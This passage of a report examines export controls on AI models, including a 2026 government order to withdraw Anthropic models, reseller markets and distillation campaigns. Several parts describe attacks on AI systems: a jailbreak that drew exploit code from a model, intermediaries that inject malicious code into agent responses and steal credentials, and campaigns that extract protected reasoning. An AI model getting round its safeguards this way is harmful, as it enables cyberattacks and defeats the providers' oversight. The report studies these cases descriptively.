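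To avoid the restriction, a data centre now has to know where its larger customers and their parent companies are based. This is a form of customer identification, even though the rule is framed as a control on chips. The rule leaves smaller customers largely alone, much as Egan and Heim recommended, and does not require a model provider to identify the people who use applications built on its models.

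### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government came closest to imposing such a requirement in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals. Anthropic received the instruction on 12 June, three days after releasing the models, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export, re-export or transfer either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes.

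According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as users abroad. This follows the logic of a "deemed export" under American rules, where giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

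The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but extending one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

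### Why Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Location would have been little help, because an IP address can suggest that a user is in Chicago but not whether they are an American, a permanent resident or a French student on a visa. Credit cards and ordinary driving licences don't show nationality either. Anthropic would have needed a passport or proof of permanent residence from every user before answering another request.

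Even that would have covered only people with Anthropic accounts. If the homework app had switched to Fable 5 on the model's release day, Anthropic would have known the company, or perhaps only its gateway, and received at most a code for each pupil. The app would have had to collect proof of nationality from every pupil and block those without it, and Anthropic would have had to trust the results.

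The licence system could not realistically have considered Fable 5's foreign users one by one. It was designed for tens of thousands of applications a year, and Anthropic said the order recalled a commercial model that the company had made available to hundreds of millions of people.

Employers are better placed than model providers to check users' nationality because they know who their employees are. Companies that work with controlled technology already check the nationality of employees who will have access to it. A bank could probably have limited Fable 5 to its American staff within a few weeks. This would have been much harder for a consumer app with no employment records.

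Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to mention that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that this was an effort to comply with the order. Collecting this information would make a future order easier to follow, but Anthropic would also have to store sensitive information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

### What happened to applications

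Applications that depended on Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to also look for indirect uses, such as in automated agents, internal tools and sales platforms. Some products adopt a provider's latest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

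A builder could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model still available, if its product worked well enough on that model. Greenberg Traurig warned that switching might still require the builder to review its promises to customers, testing and data-handling rules. A gateway could make the switch automatically, but a builder in medicine or finance might want to know beforehand which model would produce an answer.

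The damage was probably smaller than the order's scope suggests, because the models had been out for only three days. A company is unlikely to have rebuilt its whole product around Fable 5 in that time. If the government had withdrawn a model after a year, many more applications would have depended on it.

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company argued that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. The order applied so widely that Legion's Canadian staff lost access because of a concern about military intelligence in other countries.

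### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they got around its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

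Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack. These results are fairly strong evidence that the Amazon report did not reveal a capability unique to Fable 5, but they do not settle how well the safeguards would have withstood a more determined attacker.

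Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department many of the questions a builder would have wanted answered. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. The department had given Anthropic no detailed written explanation with the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law had not required them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

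### How access returned

On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 remained restricted.

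This was a much more workable way to control access. Anthropic now had to establish that each person worked at an approved organisation, which the organisation could confirm, rather than establish the person's nationality. This resembled the Validated End User programme, which approves a known company instead of each transaction.

This approach would not have worked for Fable 5, which was for the general public. Anthropic and the government instead changed the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers found both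 extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Builders of coding tools therefore got back a slightly less useful model, though this is surely better than not having it.

At the same time, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. The proposed ratings would consider how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

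The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. The approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners.

None of these changes gave Anthropic a way to separate Americans from foreigners, which it had lacked when it was forced to withdraw the models from everyone. The government decided that this was no longer necessary because the new safeguards would apply to all users.

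### Is access to a model an export?

The answer matters to builders because it determines whether the government could do this again under existing law. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law fits model weights best because they can be copied and sent abroad, but API customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, so it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

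Outputs are harder to classify. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for using a controlled cyber weapon, the user would plainly receive them, and they might count as technology, though an essay on *Macbeth* would not. On this theory, the provider would have to classify what the model writes, and the natural remedy would be to block dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order, which restricted the models themselves, did not mention individual outputs or identify the controlled items they would help to develop.

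The government's case looks weakest on remote access. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on as evidence that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

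The government could reply that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a competitor can send the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

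The order's legal grounds also don't fit its scope well. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to both a Canadian lawyer and a Russian spy. The government might argue that Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart, so any foreign user might have been the spy. That argument is somewhat persuasive for Mythos 5, but it would allow the government to restrict almost any online service whose customers are hard to identify.

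The restrictions ended a week after Legion sued, so the courts may not decide the question in this case. BIS's November rule avoids some of the difficulty because it restricts data-centre chips according to who uses them, and chips are undoubtedly items that BIS can control.

### Approval without a published standard

The June order also changed how providers release new models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could test advanced models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the government would get access for up to 30 days and would help providers choose the trusted partners who received a model early. The executive order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence.

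OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The government approved the broader launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

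That description of the pressure on providers seems right, although they have more room to negotiate than an exporter that has been refused a licence. The government now also has a say in who counts as a trusted partner, which matters more for verifying end users. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could approve its political allies and refuse their opponents without telling anyone. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but an outsider would struggle to find out.

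The government finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, in Lawfare, that the public still doesn't know which models it covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents providers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

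The pump maker can look up the control list, the Entity List and the red flags before it accepts an order. A company that wants early access to a new model can't look up what it would have to prove to the government, and a provider can't show its customers the standard it is applying.

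## How is diversion through intermediaries detected, for exports and for model access?

The pump maker in Ohio can screen its distributor against every government list and collect a signed end-user statement, and the distributor can still resell the pumps to a weapons laboratory a week later. Checks before a sale only cover the buyers the seller knows about. To catch diversion, someone has to notice that the named buyer is an implausible customer for the goods, or find out after the sale that the goods went elsewhere. Model providers have the same problem with resellers but must look for evidence in different places.

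### How goods reach a forbidden buyer

Diverted goods mostly travel through ordinary trade. The pump maker's distributor may buy pumps to keep in stock and know nothing about the laboratory that later gets them from a trading company. The maker's records don't go beyond the sale to the distributor.

Some buyers hide more deliberately, behind a shell company that exists on paper but does little real business. Shell companies are cheap to register and easy to abandon once a government has listed them. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four men with sending Nvidia's AI chips to China through a company called Janford Realtor, which had never handled a property deal, according to the indictment. Shell companies often share an address, so in 2024 BIS began putting addresses on the Entity List as well as names, starting with eight in Hong Kong. Registering a new company at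 one of those addresses no longer helps a buyer much.

Goods may also pass through a third country. This transshipment is legal and very common, and ports such as Singapore and Dubai handle a lot of it. It becomes diversion when the paperwork lists the third country as the final destination and the goods then move on to a buyer who could not have received them directly. Local customs officers may have no reason to stop the goods, since their own country's law may allow the sale.

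### How investigators find diverted goods

Red flags for diversion concern the route as much as the buyer. The final destination might be a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others, or the delivery address might be a flat. A buyer in a country with little industry might start ordering specialised parts just after a nearby country loses access to them. Each of these can have an innocent explanation.

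Customs data can reveal patterns that no single seller would notice. After Western countries restricted exports to Russia in 2022, their exports of some restricted goods to Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and other nearby countries rose several-fold, far more than local demand could plausibly explain. Analysts can also compare records from both ends of a trade route. If one country reports sending 1,000 pumps and the other reports receiving 300, the missing 700 may have gone somewhere else. The two countries may also just count differently, so such a gap is more useful for choosing where to investigate than for proving a case.

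The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have made these comparisons easier with the Common High Priority List, which lets manufacturers and customs officers in different countries watch for the same goods. It contains 50 customs codes, many of them for electronic parts of the kind found in Russian weapons in Ukraine.

Serial numbers and other markings let investigators trace a recovered item. They ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask each buyer who bought it next, until a company can't or won't answer. In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which American rules barred from making such chips for Huawei. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added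 it to the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC could identify its customer fairly quickly, but establishing how the chip got from Sophgo to Huawei was much harder.

Many cases depend on tips from employees, competitors or banks that notice odd payments. BIS encouraged such tips in 2023 by promising companies that reporting someone else's violation could earn them credit if BIS later penalised them. Officials can follow up a tip with an end-use check.

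### The case of AI chips

AI chips should be easier to track than vacuum pumps because they are expensive, a few companies make nearly all of them, and large numbers of them are useful only in a building with a lot of electricity.

BIS's May 2025 guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips tells sellers to be wary of customers that first started buying such chips after October 2022, when the United States introduced its main restrictions on selling them to China. Another red flag is a data centre that can't or won't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it has ordered. This seems one of the better tests on the list, because a power supply is much harder to fake than a letter.

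Trade data is of limited use for detecting chip diversion. Customs codes group AI servers with many ordinary computers, and the billing address on an invoice may not be where the chips went. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. Most of this difference was probably innocent, since companies often have their invoices sent to a regional office, but it makes sales figures by country a poor guide to where the chips are.

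Prosecutions better show the scale of individual schemes. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China.

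In a far larger case from March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Super Micro itself. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that inspectors were shown dummy machines, which a site visit can catch only if the inspector can tell what is in the rack.

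Independent estimates of the total are very uncertain. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. In July, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that there was no evidence of any diversion, but that claim is hard to defend after Hsu's guilty plea.

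The New York case suggests that the bottom of the CNAS range is too low. If servers cost about $40,000 per chip, which is a rough guess, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. A single scheme would then have moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate for all of 2024, though the scheme took place in a different year and prosecutors still have to prove their figures.

What counts as smuggling can also change. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, so a type of chip that was once contraband could become eligible for a licence within a year.

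### The market in unauthorised model access

People buy unofficial model access for some of the same reasons people buy smuggled chips: the official seller won't serve their country, won't accept their payment or charges too much. Resellers may get their supply from shared subscriptions, free allowances, promotional credits or stolen keys.

Free allowances alone support a sizeable trade. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to chatbots and coding tools as an API. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of them had appeared in 2026. Some projects may serve only the person who installed them, so the count is not an estimate of the number of resellers. There is also no good estimate of the volume of unauthorised traffic, even one as rough as the range for chips.

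A very low price is the most visible warning sign. OpenRouter charges the same prices as the model providers and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add money, according to Huxiu. An intermediary that pays the official price can't sell access for a tenth of it without losing money. But some intermediaries accept losses to attract users. Justin Sun, the founder of b.ai, said it was spending at least 100,000 yuan a day on subsidies. A low price is therefore a good reason to ask where the access comes from, but it doesn't prove diversion.

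### What customers of unofficial APIs receive

A customer of an unofficial API may not get the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shadow APIs, their term for services that sell indirect access to well-known models, get around regional restrictions and don't document where their access comes from. They found 17 in the code behind 187 academic papers. In their starting sample from two 2024 conferences, 92 projects used a commercial model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API.

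Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted. Many customers in this market are therefore researchers running ordinary experiments, who break a provider's access rules but do nothing else the provider would object to.

The researchers chose three popular services and compared eight models on each with the official versions. Press accounts often repeat two of their figures, which are correct but easy to misread: a performance gap of up to 47.21% and failed identity checks in 45.83% of cases.

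The performance gap of up to 47.21 percentage points is the worst result for one model on one test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the unofficial ones. Across the medical and legal tests, the average fall was about 15 to 17 points, depending on the service. On science and mathematics, one service averaged within three points of the official results.

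For the identity check, the researchers sent each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model failed, which gives the 45.83%. The method seems fairly reliable. On test services the researchers built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average.

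The two figures describe different faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the large drop, passed the identity check at all three services, so something other than an obvious substitution must have made its answers worse. Huxiu blames limits on computing time and heavier filtering, which is possible, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause. Four of the 11 identity-check failures matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. In other cases the customer seems to have received a much cheaper model. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model.

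Such a substitution also makes oversight harder. If the homework company buys "GPT-5" from such a service and a pupil receives a dangerous answer, OpenAI may have no record of the request because it never reached OpenAI's model. OpenAI then couldn't trace a complaint to a request, and a ban would have no effect on the app.

A later study weakly supports the link between price and quality. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 intermediaries that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each one factual questions that the official model could answer and cheaper models tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. Disclosed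 changes, such as a fallback to another model, could also explain some of the differences.

When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of intermediary and model, seven pairs gained or lost a flag. An intermediary that passes may therefore fail within weeks, and a provider that tests a gateway only when the gateway applies for approval will learn little about how it behaves later.

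For identical requests, five intermediaries also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the small pieces of text that providers charge for) than the official API did. The researchers could confirm that one of them had charged for the extra tokens, but they couldn't tell whether it had added text to the request or only changed the count.

### Malicious intermediaries

An intermediary can usually read and change everything that passes through it. This matters most for agents, because an agent may carry out any command in the response it receives. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid intermediaries, bought from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free intermediaries inserted malicious code into the responses.

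The researchers also sent monitored credentials through the intermediaries. Seventeen intermediaries accessed credentials for Amazon's cloud, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 17 were free services. Credential theft can cause harm later and elsewhere, so a customer who examines only the model's answers will not see it.

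About 2% of the intermediaries inserted malicious code, whereas Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertion in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible, because at a rate of 2%, a sample of 20 intermediaries would contain none that did this about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also left out services that accept only cryptocurrency or lack an English interface, and their harmless, standalone requests might not have triggered an attack. They did find four intermediaries that returned commands for the customer's software to run despite instructions not to, but none of the four did so in the second round.

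Liu and colleagues then deliberately leaked their own OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly protected decoy intermediaries, which handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials belonging to other people. Help Net Security explains that real services had been routing requests through the decoys. A request can pass through several intermediaries, and the customer normally knows only the first. The laboratory's vacuum pump passed through intermediaries in a similar way, but every company that handles a request can also read and alter it.

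*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell from the answer alone whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. The paper proposes running intermediaries inside protected hardware whose software customers can verify. This would protect honest customers who choose such a service, but it wouldn't help against an intermediary whose customers want to stay hidden from the provider.

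### Extraction of outputs through many accounts

Resellers also supply customers who want to distil a competing model, which means training it on large numbers of the original model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique when the provider permits it. CNAS (2026) mentions companies that distil their own models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. Whether a request is legitimate can therefore depend on which account sends it.

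In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

The extraction campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts were spread over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms, so no single company could see the whole network.

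Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A customs agency would rarely get such a close view of a smuggling operation. But detection didn't stop the campaign immediately, because the network replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

OpenAI made similar accusations. Just Security reports that it told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google had also observed attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another operation, which had begun by the first week of July. The operators sought protected reasoning, the internal working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI normally withholds. They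 did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations.

OpenAI linked part of this campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Anthropic gave more detail about its own attributions, including request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't examine the underlying records. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls. These interests are no reason to dismiss the accusations, but the accusations would be much easier to judge if an independent body had seen the logs.

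The American government has sided with the companies. ASIS International quotes a White House memo from April 2026 that describes campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that advised providers to share intelligence and to alter their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

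On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described how the company combines protections on individual requests with investigations of whole campaigns. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* that OpenAI now closes thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. These totals give some indication of OpenAI's effort, but they don't show what share of coordinated accounts it catches or how many of the closed accounts belonged to innocent people.

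OpenAI has also made it harder to extract its models' reasoning, which helps even when it doesn't know who is asking. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). These figures cover only the attacks that OpenAI tried. The protection doesn't cover the models' ordinary answers, which a reseller's customers can still train on.

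### Microsoft's case against resellers of stolen access

Some resellers use other people's accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a service that sold access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft, the group used keys stolen from paying customers and sold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards. Users made harmful images with the service, including sexual images of celebrities.

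The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public in January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. It called the group Storm-2139.

Besides shutting down the site, the seizure produced leads. Microsoft says members of the group began speculating online about who had been identified, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Closing the stolen accounts would not have produced those leads and would have punished customers who were already victims. But a lawsuit takes months and requires a court with some power over the defendants or their equipment, so Microsoft could hardly sue every seller of cheap access.

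### The account closures of November 2026

OpenAI had already acted against resold subscriptions in the summer. DoNews' *OpenAI回应Codex限额异常* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI investigated complaints about usage limits on its coding tool, Codex, and found that many of the affected users had turned subscriptions into shared API traffic. The news item is machine-written and deserves some caution.

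The wave of account closures that users reported in November may have had the same purpose, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) dates the reports to 7 November and calls them unverified, while the Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin dates them to the 8th, probably because of the time difference between America and China. The closures reportedly hit accounts used to resell or share access, as well as student accounts and accounts registered in countries with low prices.

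Jiqizhixin reports that about five days earlier, OpenAI had started limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, and its approval rule for intermediaries was due to take effect on the 20th. The timing makes a campaign against resellers plausible. OpenAI's later statement about closing thousands of accounts a week also fits, but it describes enforcement in general and doesn't mention these closures.

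### Which methods carry over to model access?

Model providers have a good counterpart to some of the methods that catch diverted goods, and nothing comparable for others.

| Detection method for exports | Counterpart for model access | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags | Suspicious prices, payments and traffic | Well |
| Customs and trade data | None at present | Poorly |
| Serial numbers | Marked requests that the provider looks up in its logs | Well, if the provider holds the logs |
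| Site visits | Test purchases and audits of approved gateways | Fairly well |
| Tips | Reports from victims, researchers and other providers | Fairly well |
| Shared list of high-priority goods | Shared indicators of suspicious accounts | Partly |

Red flags work better for model access than for exports, because a provider can keep looking for them after the sale. But an honest gateway is hard to tell from a secret reseller, since both send many unrelated requests at all hours from one account. OpenAI's approval rule should help, because OpenAI knows which gateways it has approved and so has more reason to question any other account that behaves like one. A university or a large employer might still look much the same, though.

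Two customs services record a shipment independently, and researchers can often study their figures. Model access has no real counterpart to this data. No government collects statistics on model requests, and providers don't publish their own by customer or destination.

A similar check might work for approved gateways. A gateway could report how many tokens of each OpenAI model it had sold, and OpenAI could compare those figures with what it had served to that gateway. If the gateway had sold ten billion tokens of a model and OpenAI had served six billion, the other four billion would have come from a different model, an unauthorised account or false billing. Stored answers and access through cloud platforms would complicate the comparison, but the provider would at least know which gateway to question.

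Tracing works best when the provider starts it. OpenAI could buy access from a reseller, send a distinctive phrase and search its logs for the account that sent it, as it could have done with FoloToy's bear. Large pools of accounts make this slower, but still possible. If a reseller spread requests at random over 20,000 accounts, a thousand marked requests would expose about 975 accounts. Exposing 90% of the accounts would take roughly 46,000 requests, which would cost less than $500 at one cent each. A real reseller would use its accounts less evenly and open new ones during the search, so the provider would have to keep buying access.

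Discovered misuse is harder to trace back to its source for model access than for exports. A drone part may have a serial number, but a scam email contains nothing that identifies the account that produced it. A provider could search its logs for the email's wording, but it would find a match only if its own model had written the email, the scammer hadn't edited it and the records still existed.

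A test purchase provides much of the information a site visit would, at a fraction of the cost. It can show that a service sells access, and perhaps which account it uses, but not who its other customers are. To learn that, the provider needs the intermediary's records, which it can demand from an approved gateway but not from an anonymous seller. A provider could also leak decoy keys, as Liu and colleagues did to study the market, to find out which services pick up stolen keys.

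Relatively few people tip off providers about resellers. Somebody whose key has been stolen will notice the bill and complain, but a person who knowingly bought cheap access and received the wrong model has much less reason to contact the provider, which might close the account or refuse to help. Researchers partly make up for this. Hou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both reported their findings to the model providers.

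For model access, the closest equivalent to the Common High Priority List is the technical information that Anthropic says it shares with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities. This information consists of signs of suspicious activity rather than a list of goods to watch. A list of sensitive tasks would be harder to use than a list of customs codes, because distillers often ask for ordinary things, such as data analysis and code. As with a shared safety identifier, one company's mistake could also spread, in this case to several providers, and nobody outside the companies can see how often that happens.

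The provider's greatest advantage is timing, because whoever runs the model receives each request immediately and in full, whereas investigators may take years to learn that a chip has been diverted. But the logs contain what the last intermediary sent, which may differ from what the end user wrote, and many logs are deleted after 30 days. Chips can be examined for much longer. An inspector who gets into a data centre in 2028 can still read the serial number of a chip made in 2025, count the others in the rack and perhaps confiscate them. Once a competitor has copied a model's answers into its training data, the provider can't identify, count or recover them.

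## How do export controls divide duties and liability among sellers, brokers and resellers?

Suppose investigators find 40 of the Ohio company's vacuum pumps in a weapons laboratory. A foreign distributor and a trading company resold the pumps, a freight forwarder moved them, and a bank financed the deal. Under American law, every one of these companies can be liable over the same pumps, even if another has already been punished. What the government has to prove depends on what each company did and, for some violations, on what it knew.

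### Civil liability without intent

The first violation listed in *Part 764*, the enforcement section of BIS's export rules, is doing anything the rules prohibit, and intent isn't mentioned there. If the pumps needed a licence and the maker shipped them without one, BIS can fine the maker even if the maker honestly misread the control list. Lawyers call this strict liability, and a federal appeals court accepted it for civil export penalties in a 1993 case about Iran Air.

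Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, paid the maximum penalty under this system. It sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer on the Entity List, without a licence. BIS (2026) valued the shipments at about $126 million and set the penalty at twice that. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the rules, but BIS did not have to disprove that to impose a civil penalty.

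For criminal liability, however, prosecutors must show that the violation was willful. A convicted individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Strict liability also covers less than it seems to, because some export rules apply only if the seller knows certain facts. For example, a small pump that needs no licence for a food factory needs one if the maker knows it is going to a nuclear weapons programme. Liability under these rules therefore depends heavily on what counts as knowing.

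### What counts as knowledge

The export rules define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. The definition dates from 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and American anti-bribery law applies the same idea to companies that pay bribes through agents.

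If a salesperson at the pump maker noticed that the trading company's contact had an email address at the weapons laboratory, and the sales manager said not to ask about it, the maker would struggle to claim ignorance. If the maker had instead checked a plausible end-user statement and found nothing odd, it probably wouldn't have knowledge, even if the statement was a lie.

Ordinary carelessness is not supposed to count as knowledge. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition, which would have moved it closer to covering carelessness, but BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* still quoted the old wording in 2025. However, the same order refers to circumstances that should have prompted further checks, so in practice BIS seems to treat some fairly serious carelessness as knowledge. Most companies settle, so courts seldom rule on whether that is right.

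### Helping with a violation, or carrying on after one

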